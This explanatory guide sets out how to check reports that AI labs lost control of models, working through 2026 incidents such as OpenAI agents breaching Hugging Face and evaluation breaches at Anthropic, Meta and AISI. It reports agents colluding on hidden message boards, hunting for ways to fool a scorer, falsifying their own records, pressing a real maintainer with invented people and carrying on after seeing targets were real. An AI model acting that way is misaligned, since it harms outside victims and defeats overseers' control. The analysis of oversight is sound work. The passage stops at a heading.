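# How to check reports that an AI lab lost control of a model, and how such reports spread

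## What a report of lost control claims, and who holds the evidence

A report that an AI lab has lost control of a model claims that the model took actions in the world that its operators had not approved and, in stronger versions, could not prevent. Between May and September 2026, the developers of several leading models published such reports themselves, disclosing that their systems had reached real companies, public websites and a government statistics portal. *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* (Bouke, 2026) collects 22 incidents from January 2025 to September 2026 that have a primary source, meaning a document by someone with direct access to the evidence, such as a developer, victim, investigator or authority. Rumours with no source circulate alongside these documents and often use the same words.

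A language model on its own produces text. Developers turn it into an agent by connecting it to tools, so that some of that text runs a command, opens a web page or sends a message. A chatbot responds to a prompt, while an agent carries out tasks on a user's behalf (Global Issues, *UN panel calls for stronger safeguards as AI agents advance*, 2026). Ordinary code, which engineers call scaffolding, connects the model to its tools. It assembles what the model reads, passes on the model's commands and may filter both. "The AI" in a headline is therefore a system with several parts, and *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) traces incidents to faults in any of them, from the training data to the wording of the task.

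An evaluation is a test in which developers or outside testers measure what a model can or will do. To measure hacking skill, testers tell an agent to break into a practice target. They run the test in a sandbox, a computing environment meant to keep the model's actions from affecting outside systems. A sandbox has a blocked or filtered internet connection, accounts with few permissions, and no working passwords within reach. The agent is supposed to attack the practice target, so its behavior is a problem only if it attacks something else. Twelve of Bouke's 22 incidents happened in evaluations, six in internal tests, and three in training or evaluation environments from which agents reached public services. Only one happened in deployment, with a product in ordinary use.

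### Five claims in one headline

Take an invented headline, "AI escapes its lab and hacks a company". It packs in five separate claims:

1. Something happened to a computer system outside the laboratory.
2. An AI did it.
3. No human directed that step.
4. The AI defeated a working barrier on the way.
5. The operators did not know, or knew and could not stop it.

Any of these can be true while the next is false. Failed updates and human thieves also cause outages and break-ins, so damage alone is not evidence of an AI. A true story about a leak from a lab may not involve any action by a model. *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026) notes that the existence of Claude Mythos Preview, then unreleased, became public in March 2026 because its developer, Anthropic, had left data about it in an unsecured cache.

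An AI can also do the damage on a person's orders. Ezell and colleagues describe EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant with access to its user's email. An attacker could send a message containing hidden instructions, and the model behind the assistant would leak confidential data without any action by the user. Microsoft fixed the flaw after researchers reported it. The words "that step" matter because a person starts every evaluation and sets its task. Bouke records a "target collision" in four of his incidents, where the practice target coincided with a real system. An agent that attacks the real system in such a case may be following its instructions exactly.

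An act that nobody directed does not show that the model defeated a barrier, either. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) cites a coding agent that wiped a company's live database although its user had told it to change nothing. Bouke's record contains a deletion of this kind from July 2025 and attributes it to permissions. The agent disobeyed an instruction, but it did not have to defeat a barrier because the system allowed the deletion. Bouke lists "open egress", a route to the internet out of an environment that was meant to be isolated, in 19 of the 22 incidents. He codes reported misconfiguration separately and finds it in only six, so the "open egress" label alone does not show whether somebody left the route open or the agent forced it.

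A model can break through a barrier while the people in charge watch. Researchers have built benchmarks, including some in Bouke's survey, that test whether a model can get out of a container, a sealed-off compartment inside a computer. The testers ask the model to try and see whether it succeeds. Operators can also be unaware of an event that involved no broken barrier. Bouke dates the Australian statistics portal event to 18 June 2026, its detection by the developer to 11 August and its disclosure to 24 September. By those dates, the developer did not know about the event for 54 days, but that interval is not evidence of how strong the sandbox was.

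The claim that people "could not stop it" needs particular care, because an agent that keeps going is not necessarily resisting anyone. An early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 tried to abort its task, but the command failed because of a misconfiguration. The model tried to give up seven more times, which looks like persistence from outside. In another set of tests, Google's Gemini stopped in all three of its intrusions once it had recognised that the target was real. But 13 of the 22 reports describe the agent carrying on instead of stopping or asking for help, and five give no information about whether it stopped.

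### Three verdicts, one claim at a time

A claim is confirmed when a primary source supports it with details that can be checked and no better evidence contradicts it. It is unconfirmed when no primary source supports or contradicts it. An unconfirmed claim may still be true, because the people with the records may not have spoken. A claim is refuted when there is evidence that would be impossible or very unlikely if the claim were true. A company's denial rarely meets that standard by itself, since a company might deny a true report as readily as a false one. Server records showing that the supposedly hacked machine ran normally all day would come much closer.

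Each claim gets its own verdict because the five claims rest on different records, which may support some claims and contradict others. Judging the story as a whole can lead readers to accept or reject too much. If a newspaper confirms that a company suffered an intrusion, readers may think it has also confirmed that an AI escaped. If a sceptic shows that the sandbox had an open internet connection, readers may conclude that the whole story was invented, although this refutes only the claim that the model defeated a barrier.

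If a reader is 90% sure of each of the five claims, and the claims are independent, the reader should be only 59% sure that the whole headline is true. In practice the claims are not independent (if an AI hacked a company, then a company was hacked), but the whole story still can't be more probable than its least probable claim. That is usually the claim about the barrier or the claim that the operators were helpless, which also add most of the drama.

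Even with a primary source, the accurate verdict on some of the five is often "unconfirmed". Bouke had a second reader go through the same 22 incidents without seeing the first set of answers. The two readings agreed in 86% of cases on whether several agents had acted together, in 77% on whether the agent had stopped, and in only 55% on whether the agent could have completed its task within the rules. In almost all the disagreements on that last question, one reader inferred a definite answer from the text and the other answered "unknown". Newspaper readers have less information, so they presumably make such inferences more often.

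### Containment failure, escape, misconfiguration, loss of control

A containment failure occurs when a model reaches systems its operators meant to keep it from, whatever the cause. A sandbox escape is a containment failure in which the model defeats a working barrier. A misconfiguration is a human error in setting up a test, such as leaving internet access open. It can cause a containment failure without any escape, or go unnoticed for months with no effect. Both can contribute to the same failure, as when a model defeats one working barrier and then passes through a second that someone left open by mistake.

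Bouke puts the underlying distinction in a formula. At a given attempt *t*, the chance that an agent produces an effect outside its approved scope is

*e<sub>t</sub>* = *a<sub>t</sub>* × *b<sub>t</sub>*

where *a<sub>t</sub>* is the chance that the agent tries something out of scope and *b<sub>t</sub>* is the chance that the environment lets the try succeed. Two experiments that he discusses show how far these come apart. In one, a model attempted prohibited actions in 82% of runs and carried them out in 41%, so about half the runs with an attempt ended in success. In the other, a model made an attempt in 23 of 25 runs and succeeded in three, or about 13% of the runs in which it tried. The second model was, if anything, the more inclined to break the rules, and it did far less. Misconfiguration raises *b*. A sandbox escape worth the name is a success where *b* was low.

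Incident reports seldom allow anyone to work out either number. Someone writes the report after an attempt has worked, and leaves out how many earlier attempts the environment blocked. A reader can learn from it that a model got through, but not whether that model tries harder than others or merely met a weaker fence. (Bouke adds that the two factors are not cleanly separable causes, since what an agent attempts depends partly on what its surroundings offer.)

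"Loss of control" is the least settled of the four terms. It refers to a state in which operators cannot direct or stop a model, or do not know that they need to, but definitions vary widely. Stix and colleagues, of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, compare two of the most widely negotiated ones. The European Union's Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI, which accompanies the EU's AI law, defines the risk as arising from "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". The *International AI Safety Report*, an expert review, requires that AI systems "operate outside of anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining control". Stix and colleagues apply both definitions to the wiped database. The incident plausibly meets the EU definition, because the user could not reliably direct the agent, but it does not meet the report's, because regaining control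 was simple. By the same reasoning, a model that cheats on a test meets the EU definition but falls far short of the report's.

Other definitions set different thresholds. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) defines loss of control from the developer's point of view, as the point when developers can no longer reliably predict or steer the system. It distinguishes this from misalignment, when a system doesn't pursue the objectives its developers intend, because adequate safety measures may still control a misaligned system. A bill by the US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal lists several conditions, any one of which is enough. One is that the system operates beyond the scope its designers or operators intended, which would cover almost every containment failure. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026)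 is broader still and defines control as setting and reaching goals. By that definition, people can lose some degree of control to AI that is far from superhuman, and this has been possible for a long time.

Bollinger and colleagues, who asked whether outsiders could detect loss of control from public information, accept that a chatbot getting round one of its own restrictions is technically a loss of control event. They cite a British project that found 698 credible incidents of scheming (roughly, covert or deceptive pursuit of a goal) in publicly shared conversations between October 2025 and March 2026. Yet in the same paper, they wrote in June 2026 that nobody could validate their detection methods on real incidents because none had been confirmed. These statements are compatible because the paper uses "loss of control" in both a weaker and a stronger sense. One of the experts they interviewed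 called the term "poorly defined to date".

Stix and colleagues propose three degrees of loss of control instead of a single threshold. "Deviation" covers harm that is fairly easy to contain, "bounded" loss of control covers great damage that people can still contain at great cost, and "strict" loss of control is permanent and maximally severe, as in human extinction. They place the boundary between deviation and bounded loss of control at about $1.4 billion of economic damage, a figure they adapted from a US government risk assessment and do not present as exact. An intrusion that its operators halt within days would normally count as a deviation on this scale. They worry about "crying wolf", where people stop listening because reports use the same term for every deviation as for extinction.

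The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which the UN General Assembly set up, counts control as lost when people have no dependable way to steer, limit or halt an AI system that acts on its own (*Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026*, 2026). In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had intruded into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and the panel cautiously applied the term to this intrusion. It concluded that people had overlooked basic cybersecurity practices, but was more concerned that agents had pursued goals nobody gave them. The brief behind the panel's statement, as quoted in Common Dreams' *After OpenAI Cyberattack, UN Panel Warns Current Guardrails Are 'Unraveling'*, lists failures in network isolation, credential handling, monitoring and response. The first two matter for judging whether the agents defeated a working barrier,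 and the last two for judging whether the operators knew what was happening and could intervene.

### Who holds the evidence

Ezell and colleagues argue that an investigator needs three kinds of data. Activity logs record every input and output of the agent and its parts: the developer's standing instructions, the user's request, web pages or emails the agent read, the model's written reasoning, the commands it issued, and the time of each. System documentation and access cover the exact model version, recent changes to it, its settings and, in severe cases, the model itself. Tool information shows what the agent could reach, with whose credentials and permissions, and what state the tool was in before and after.

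Hardly any of this evidence appears where the public looks. The AI Incident Database and the incident monitor of the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, collect cases from news articles, which rarely contain logs. Other databases rely on voluntary reports, which usually leave out sensitive information. These collections can be used to sort incidents by sector or type of harm, but not to establish causes. Ezell and colleagues give the example of two accidents involving the same self-driving vehicle, one after unexpected braking and the other after it misread a stop sign. A database without these details may record both as the same failure. The equivalent mistake with reports of lost control is to record an agent that broke through its containment, an agent whose containment was left open and an agent following a criminal's orders all as "AI escapes".

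Set against the five claims, the records divide up roughly as follows.

| Claim | Records that bear on it | Who usually holds them |
|---|---|---|
| Something happened to an outside system | Server and account logs, altered files | The victim |
| An AI did it | The agent's activity log, matched by time and address to the victim's logs | Developer or tester, with the victim or network provider for the match |
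| No human directed that step | Standing instructions, user requests, outside text the agent read | Developer or tester |
| The AI defeated a working barrier | Network settings, permissions and credentials at the time; blocked attempts | Whoever built the test environment |
| The operators did not know or could not stop it | Alerts, detection dates, shutdown commands and their effects | The developer |

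The developer is listed as holding evidence in most rows, which is the central difficulty in checking these reports. Its logs are the best evidence of what the agent received and did, but they do not show what else was happening inside the victim's systems, or whether another intruder was there. A model's written reasoning is valuable but not wholly reliable. Ezell and colleagues cite research showing that it does not always match the process that produced the action, and that training against incriminating reasoning can lead models to hide the behaviour. Logs are also kept for a limited time. In 2025 Anthropic kept customers' inputs and outputs for 30 days by default and for up to two years where it detected a violation of its rules, and both Anthropic and OpenAI offered some approved customers no retention at all. Developers may well keep records of their own tests for longer. If they do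 not, the evidence of an event that goes unnoticed for 54 days could be deleted before anyone looks for it.

A developer that discloses an incident early gets to describe it first. Waiting gives the developer time to close the hole and establish what happened, and perhaps to avoid liability, since Ezell and colleagues consider the law on AI incident data unclear enough to discourage full reporting. A developer can also benefit from dramatising the incident. For a company that sells capable agents, saying "our model outwitted the defences" is less damaging than saying "we left the internet connected". An admission of carelessness deserves more weight because it runs against the developer's interest, though it can still help the developer if it draws attention away from what the model did once it was out.

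Victims hold the strongest evidence that something happened. Their server logs show which accounts and addresses connected, when, and what they read or changed, but not what instruction led to the connection or whether a person or a program sent it. Bollinger and colleagues give activity at an inhuman pace a low value as a sign of an autonomous AI, because ordinary automation can easily mimic it. A victim therefore often needs the developer to identify the intruder. The victim has reason to disclose the incident so that its customers can protect themselves, and reason to wait until it has repaired the weakness. It may also prefer to blame a highly capable AI rather than an old password.

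Outside testers are companies or institutes that evaluate other people's models. They know how they built the sandbox, which is evidence that most people arguing about the word "escape" lack. They may hold full transcripts of their own runs, but not necessarily the model's training history, and they may not notice effects on a third party until somebody complains. Sometimes the incident happened during a tester's own evaluation, so the tester is explaining its own test environment. Three entries in Bouke's record, involving models from three different developers, come from evaluations by the same firm, Irregular. A tester in that position depends on developers for access and often for income, which gives it a reason to be tactful, but a striking finding brings it public attention.

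Cloud and network providers rent out the computers and carry the traffic. Their billing and connection records could show, independently of what either party says, that a machine at the laboratory contacted a machine at the victim's company at a particular minute, but not why. Bollinger and colleagues say that these providers see traces that people watching for AI safety problems do not, and that the two groups share little information. Some network evidence is public, such as historical records of which internet addresses a domain name pointed to. But finding an agent's unexpected connections from open sources alone is hard, and Bollinger and colleagues rate its feasibility as low without a regulator's access to the data. Even less is visible from outside when somebody runs an agent entirely on their own machines. Because a provider gains little by volunteering what it knows about a paying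 customer, its silence is almost no evidence either way.

Authorities have no logs of their own unless they are the victim, but they may have the power to demand logs from everyone else and to compare one developer's incidents with another's. Ezell and colleagues doubt that regulators always have the technical staff to interpret what they receive. They also note that confidential material tends to stay with the few officials allowed to read it, so the public may learn nothing even from a thorough investigation. An agency may withhold information to protect an inquiry, or speak publicly to show that it is in charge or needs new powers. Bollinger and colleagues warn that those best placed to know, governments as well as laboratories, may lack the incentive to tell the people who would have to respond. A government may also want to avoid embarrassment if an agent has entered its own website.

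## Confirmation from two sides: the Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026

Hugging Face disclosed the July 2026 intrusion into its systems before OpenAI knew that its own models were responsible. Over the next six weeks, statements by both companies, a conference talk and two long reports added to the public record. The companies had started their investigations separately and kept separate records, so most claims about the intrusion can be checked against both companies' accounts.

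### 16 July: an intrusion with no known operator

Hugging Face told users about the intrusion on 16 July in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). The company had informed law enforcement and was working with outside forensic specialists. It advised users to replace their access tokens, the strings of characters that let a program log in to an account. According to Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026), the intruder had reached some internal databases and service credentials, and Hugging Face described the operation as "driven, end to end, by an autonomous AI agent system".

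That was enough to confirm the intrusion, because Hugging Face owns the servers, could say which parts the intruder had reached, and was admitting a weakness in its own security. It had much less evidence that the intruder was an AI agent, since victims can seldom tell an agent from ordinary automation by looking at their logs. The agent's involvement was therefore a well-informed inference, not yet a confirmed fact. Hugging Face also did not know who operated the agent. A criminal with a capable agent could have left similar traces, and nobody had yet claimed that a lab's barrier had failed or that one had lost track of a model.

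OpenAI was in the same position as the public. It contacted Hugging Face on 17 July as a worried customer to find out whether the intruder had touched OpenAI's data.

### 20 and 21 July: the two investigations meet

OpenAI found its link to the Hugging Face break-in while investigating unusual activity inside its own research network. Its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) dates the alert about this activity to 12:03 UTC on 19 July. Staff traced the activity to agents in a hacking evaluation. On 20 July, they searched files that the agents had stored in a stranger's account on another company's service and found credentials for Hugging Face. When OpenAI asked Hugging Face to replace these credentials, it learned that Hugging Face had already replaced two of them because of the break-in. In *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, Willison (2026) calls this earlier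 replacement his favourite detail of the affair.

Two intruders can find the same leaked password, so the shared credentials alone showed only that the two companies might be investigating the same incident, as OpenAI also says. But Hugging Face's investigators had also found the network name of an OpenAI server and a stranger's storage account that appeared in OpenAI's records too. It is hard to see how all of these could appear in both sets of records if the incidents were unrelated. Neither company had known what the other was looking for, so this match is the best single piece of evidence in the case. Agreement between them after 21 July counts for less, because they were then working together and OpenAI contributed to Hugging Face's post-mortem.

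OpenAI (2026) published *OpenAI and Hugging Face partner to address security incident during model evaluation* on 21 July. It attributed the intrusion to GPT-5.6 Sol, a model already on sale, and a more capable unreleased model. Both had been working on ExploitGym, a set of tasks that measure whether a model can turn a software flaw into a working attack. OpenAI had made both models less likely to refuse such tasks. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, provided a quote for the statement.

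That day OpenAI confirmed that an AI had carried out the intrusion, and Hugging Face agreed. Two further claims had only one primary source, OpenAI. The first was that no person had sent the models to Hugging Face; OpenAI had told them to hack, but only practice targets. The second was that the models had reached the internet through a previously unknown flaw in third-party software, which OpenAI's statement did not name. The statement was vague about whether the operators had known about the activity. OpenAI said its security team had found it "internally" but did not say when.

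### 27 July to 5 August: more services and earlier breakouts

Hugging Face published a technical timeline of the intrusion on 27 July, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*. An extract quoted in skybrian's *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face* says that an agent running on OpenAI models spent roughly two and a half days inside the company's infrastructure. Hugging Face had recovered about 17,600 of the agent's actions from logs it left on an outside code sandbox. The company therefore had a record of the agent's activity that did not come from the developer, which victims usually lack.

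On 28 July OpenAI added to its statement. It identified the flawed software as Artifactory, which supplied the agents with software packages, and disclosed that the models had used leaked credentials to enter four accounts on four other services. OpenAI said the models had used one account as a relay and staging post and another for storage, and had only read from the other two. It said they had also entered "a few" more accounts during other evaluations. OpenAI was now claiming harm to more outside victims, but the only evidence was its own, because it did not name the services and no one else could ask them for confirmation.

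OpenAI disclosed in a talk at the Black Hat security conference on 5 August that agents had been using improvised message boards during training since May, and that the compromise of its own systems had continued after the attack on Hugging Face ended. The public now knew of earlier breakouts, but did not yet know how OpenAI's staff had interpreted them at the time.

By mid-August OpenAI had also stated that incidents at two outside testers, the UK's AI Security Institute and the firm Irregular, were separate. Dubach, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, argues that such changes don't make an account less credible as long as they are dated. OpenAI's July updates are dated and appear above the original text, so readers can still compare the versions.

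### 26 August: the reports

OpenAI published a 37-page technical report. On the same day, METR and Redwood Research, two independent research organisations, published a 91-page analysis, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). The page counts are from Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

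Wijk and colleagues confirmed the claim that no human directed the attack. They examined the agents' instructions and found ExploitGym tasks, which told each agent to use one specified flaw against one practice target. Other agents had written the orders to attack Hugging Face. The claim then had support from outsiders who had seen the agents' inputs and reasoning.

The claim about a working barrier was partly correct. The evaluation had no direct internet connection, and the agents got out through previously unknown flaws in Artifactory. Its maker, JFrog, worked with OpenAI to reproduce the flaws and test the repairs, so a third party has seen them. The agents were also supposed to be isolated from one another, but that barrier was weak because OpenAI had given them shared credentials for a shared server. The agents used these credentials for their first message board, without exploiting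 any flaw.

The claim that the operators did not know needs splitting up by date, because OpenAI had known a good deal. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) led with the warnings:

- Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using a message board and saw instances of forbidden internet access.
- On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using Artifactory as a message board, and the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run.
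- On 5 July, after the agents' traffic had knocked the server out, responders found that agents had gained administrator-level control of it. OpenAI rebuilt the server and closed the routes it knew of.
- On 7 July, hacking evaluations resumed. Six minutes after midnight UTC, an agent was on the internet again.

OpenAI writes that the leaders responsible for detection and response had not understood that the message board existed or why it mattered. It is confirmed that OpenAI was unaware of the attack while it was happening and made the connection a week after Hugging Face had shut the agents out.

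The claim that OpenAI "could not stop it" has far less support. On 19 July, staff began ending the runs five and a half hours after the alert, and by the next day they had blocked new ones. But the repairs of early July had lasted about two days. And on 29 July, six days after staff had reported that the model family's workloads were shut down, OpenAI found and shut down another version from the same family. OpenAI also does not appear to have ended the attack on purpose. Many of the agents stopped at the same moment, around 01:30 UTC on 12 July, for reasons that Wijk and colleagues could not establish, and Hugging Face locked out the rest on 13 July.

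### The dates and the numbers

The attack on Hugging Face's infrastructure ran from 11 to 13 July. Some accounts give 9 to 13 July, a span that covers every action Hugging Face recovered, including two days of preparation outside its production systems. OpenAI times the first extraction of data from a Hugging Face server at 04:38 UTC on 11 July. Wijk and colleagues, who worked out their times from clock readings in the transcripts, put it at about 04:40. The last action Hugging Face recovered came 2.4 days later, at 14:14 UTC on 13 July, which fits the company's own figure of "roughly two and a half days" inside. The agents' activity inside OpenAI's own network continued until 19 July.

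OpenAI's agents had also used other people's leaked Hugging Face tokens on 13 and 26 May, during unrelated training work. OpenAI has no evidence that this was connected to the July attack.

| Figure | What it counts | Whose figure |
|---|---|---|
| About 17,600 | Attacker actions that Hugging Face could recover, 9 to 13 July | Hugging Face, as quoted by skybrian |
| 41 | Hugging Face production workers (programs that process datasets) on which agents ran code | OpenAI |
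| 4 | Private code repositories the agents downloaded | OpenAI |
| Tens of thousands | Agents that OpenAI launched in the ExploitGym runs | Wijk and colleagues |
| About 1,200 | Agents that took part on the main message board | Wijk and colleagues |
| About 700 | Agents that joined the attack | Wijk and colleagues |
| Over 70,000 | Messages and files on that board, 8 to 13 July | Wijk and colleagues |

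An "agent" in these counts is a single run of a model. The 700 attackers ran on two models, about 95% of them on the unreleased one. The figure of 700 comes from an automated classifier that counted supporting work, such as searching the web for leaked credentials, as participation, so it does not mean that 700 agents were inside Hugging Face's servers. The 17,600 actions are what the attacker did, and the 70,000 messages are what the agents wrote to each other, much of it about other projects, so the two figures do not conflict. The figure of 17,600 is a minimum, because Hugging Face could count only what it recovered.

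The primary reports differ on one small point, the number of working Hugging Face credentials an agent found on 10 July. OpenAI says it found 14 at 09:41 UTC, while Wijk and colleagues say it found two at about 09:40. OpenAI's figure is probably more accurate, because OpenAI had the underlying logs and the outside team often had to rely on AI-written summaries.

### What METR and Redwood could check

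Two METR staff members and one from Redwood worked at OpenAI's offices for six days over three visits. They spoke to nine researchers in some depth and received the contents of the main message board and about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' written reasoning. They took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, which they estimated was worth about $400,000.

A developer can shape the findings by selecting the evidence. Wijk and colleagues tested for this by drawing random messages from the board and checking whether the agent that wrote each one appeared in the transcripts they had. On the second visit, they had about 285 transcripts, and most of the writers were missing. OpenAI repeated the test and put the share covered at roughly 30%. It then supplied a far larger set, which it had found with a simple text search. In a new sample of 100 messages, the team traced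 99 to an agent in the set. They concluded that they had a little over 90% of the relevant activity on the board.

The transcripts also support Hugging Face's account. The company reports cutting off access on 13 July, and the agents noted in their reasoning that day that their stolen tokens had stopped working.

The investigation had considerable limits. OpenAI set the period under review, 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the transcripts date from 7 July or later. The review did not cover the breakouts in training, the later compromise of OpenAI's network, the quality of its safeguards or the extent of the damage. The team could not run the unreleased model or search OpenAI's systems themselves. They did not see OpenAI's report before publication and did not verify it. OpenAI could remove any non-public information, but the team states that it removed nothing important to their conclusions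 except where noted. They also admit that they did not want to discourage companies from inviting investigators in future, and that this influenced some judgement calls in the editing.

The transcripts were too long for three people to read, so the team gave most of the analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that carried out the attack. Wijk and colleagues found that these agents made several errors and were inclined to adopt the point of view of the agent they were reviewing. They could not rule out deliberate deception, but still had to trust the agents to a large extent.

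In at least 96 transcripts, about 7%, an agent had falsified parts of the record of its own actions. All the cases the team found were small and obvious tests, but a more skilful forgery would be harder to find.

One reader, commenting on the LessWrong copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior*, blamed OpenAI for demanding restrictive terms and then taking credit for an independent investigation. The reader wanted the investigators to have the access and editorial freedom that the US transport safety board has after a crash. The criticism of the terms is fair, but it barely weakens the findings about the agents' behaviour, because the investigators had nearly all the data on that. It matters more for questions about OpenAI's own conduct, which they did not examine. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that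 METR had acknowledged a full investigation could take weeks or months.

### Why the agents did it

In its statement of 21 July, OpenAI described the attack as an attempt to steal the test's solutions from Hugging Face's database. Wijk and colleagues concluded instead that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked.

Many of the agents were stuck. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, 198 of which no model has ever solved, and OpenAI found that 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board were among those 198. An agent passes a task by submitting a "flag", a piece of data meant to prove that it has broken into the target. The agents soon worked out how to produce flags without breaking in, but they believed the scorer would read their transcripts and reject flags obtained this way. So they searched Hugging Face for clues about how to fool this check. OpenAI had not switched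 on any such check, so the agents could have passed by submitting the flags they had.

An agent that already has the answer gains little by stealing it, which is a good reason to prefer METR's explanation. An AI classifier's labels give weaker support for it. The classifier examined 100 agents that joined the attack in the hour when recruitment peaked. It detected interest in the scorer in 97 and interest in solutions or other agents' transcripts in 89. It rated the scorer as the main motive for about 60% and solutions or transcripts for about 30%. The team did not check these labels carefully, and the agents' written reasoning is imperfect evidence of their motives. OpenAI's August report still describes the agents as looking for solutions, which may be right for a sizeable minority.

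The transcripts contradict Fortune's (2026) suggestion in late July that the models might not have regarded what they were doing as cheating. One agent wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Wijk and colleagues often found such remarks in the small samples they searched, but the agents' scruples rarely changed what they did. A search of all the transcripts found three to six agents that considered alerting a human, but none did so. A Hugging Face employee who worked on the company's timeline told Fortune that the agent "wasn't trying to break things", which may well be true even if the agent knew it had no permission.

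### OpenAI's first account against the August evidence

In late July METR listed what an investigation should establish, including which models were involved, whether they had colluded or deceived people, whether they would have done worse in other circumstances, and what in their training had caused their behaviour. OpenAI's first statement also left other points in doubt. The August reports resolve some of these questions in OpenAI's favour.

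The claim that OpenAI found the activity "internally" is literally true but misleading. OpenAI's alert concerned its own network and came six days after the attack on Hugging Face had ended. OpenAI needed a conversation with Hugging Face to connect the alert to the attack.

OpenAI had also called the test environment "highly isolated", which describes its design better than its actual condition. The environment had no direct internet connection, as OpenAI maintained throughout, but agents had been getting out through the same server since May. The July runs started two days after staff had found that server under the agents' control.

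The incidents at the four other services turned out to involve more than leaked passwords. In August OpenAI disclosed that an agent had broken into an application a customer was running on the cloud company Modal and used it as a base for the attack. Modal confirmed that its own platform was intact.

The July statement mentioned a "pre-release" model, and a week later OpenAI said this was a research prototype it had never intended to release. Wijk and colleagues were told the same and found no evidence against it, though they did not examine whether the prototype might have contributed indirectly to commercial models. OpenAI also said that Astra, its next model, was not involved. That is true of the Hugging Face intrusion, but a different model from Astra's family took part in the compromise of OpenAI's own network on 19 July.

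The agents did collude on a large scale. They also tried to deceive, but nearly all of these attempts were aimed at software. Wijk and colleagues found only weak signs that the agents tried to mislead people, such as a harmless-sounding label on a malicious change to Hugging Face's code.

The question of whether the agents would have done something worse was out of scope, so it remains unanswered. On the cause, OpenAI reports that training had sometimes rewarded cheating and tampering with the test environment, and that both became more common as training went on. It also claims that its current monitoring would have raised the alarm more than a day before the breach. Only OpenAI has the records behind these two statements, and no outsider has yet checked them.

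## Confirmed events, disputed descriptions: "escape" or open door

OpenAI's agents broke through a working barrier to reach Hugging Face, but the next incidents to become public involved no such barrier. Anthropic, Meta and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, disclosed them between 30 July and 5 August 2026. All three confirmed that AI agents had acted against real organisations or people outside the test. Commentators who accepted these facts variously described the incidents as an escape, a contractor's blunder or a publicity stunt.

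### Three disclosures in a week

Anthropic began searching its records on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's first statement about Hugging Face. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), staff reviewed 141,006 evaluation runs in which a Claude model could have reached the internet. In six of them, a model broke into a real organisation's systems. In four of the six, the model attacked the same company, so Anthropic counts three incidents.

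In each run, the model was attempting a capture-the-flag challenge, in which it had to break into a fictional company's machine and retrieve a hidden piece of data. The testing firm Irregular provided the environments. Anthropic told the model in its prompt that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. The prompt did not limit where the model could search.

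Three different models were involved, and they reacted differently to signs that their targets were real:

- Claude Opus 4.7 had an invented target whose name was also a real web address. When it had trouble reaching the practice target, it attacked the real company, took credentials and got into a database with several hundred rows of live data. In all four runs it eventually wrote in its reasoning that the system was real, and in all four it carried on. Anthropic disclosed in September that the model had also deleted records.
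- Claude Mythos 5 published a booby-trapped package on PyPI, the public registry from which programmers install Python software. To open an account it needed an email address, and it tried several ways of getting money for a phone number before it found a free email provider that worked. Fifteen real systems ran the package within about an hour. One belonged to a security company, and the model used that company's credentials to get further in. Early in the run it had written that publishing the package on the real internet would be "NOT okay", but then decided that the internet was fake, partly because the systems gave the year as 2026.
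- An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It then noticed that the account it had entered had nothing to do with the challenge, concluded that the target was real and stopped.

AISI had deliberately switched on internet access for the 122 runs described in its *Incident Report*, in which seven models attacked simulated networks. The agents could use the internet to download tools, and AISI had also turned off the developers' filters against hacking. In ten of the runs, agents took 19 actions against real people and organisations, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project and invented several people to press the maintainer to approve it. When somebody challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The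 maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, though it considers that the margin between failure and success was small in several cases.

Meta has published the least. *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (Gold, 2026) reports that a Meta spokesperson confirmed the breach after The Information revealed it. The spokesperson said that a misconfiguration by Irregular had given a model internet access and that the model had "exploited a security vulnerability". The Information also reported that the model changed the victim's internal systems. Meta promised a full account once it had the facts. Press reports named the model as Muse Spark 1.1, but its entry in the AI Incident Database notes that Meta had not publicly confirmed the model's identity or the fuller story of what it did inside the company, so the reported changes are unconfirmed.

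| Case | Did the model defeat a barrier? | Did the testers intend internet access? | What had they told the model? | What did it do outside? | Who noticed, and when? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, three breaches | No, the connection was open | No | That it was in a simulation with no internet access | Broke into three organisations; published a malicious package | Anthropic, on 23 and 24 July, in old transcripts; the earliest of the three dated from April |
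| Meta, one breach | No, according to Irregular | No | Not public | Broke into one company; reportedly changed its systems | Irregular, which told Meta; date not public |
| AISI, 19 actions in 10 of 122 runs | No, and no agent tried to break out of the sandbox | Yes, for downloading tools | Which networks were in scope and some that were not, but not how it could use the internet | Tried to plant malicious code; deceived and pressed real people | AISI's security staff, on 28 July, three days after the activity began |

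OpenAI supplied the detail about what AISI's prompt contained, and AISI the rest of its row.

### The case for "nothing escaped"

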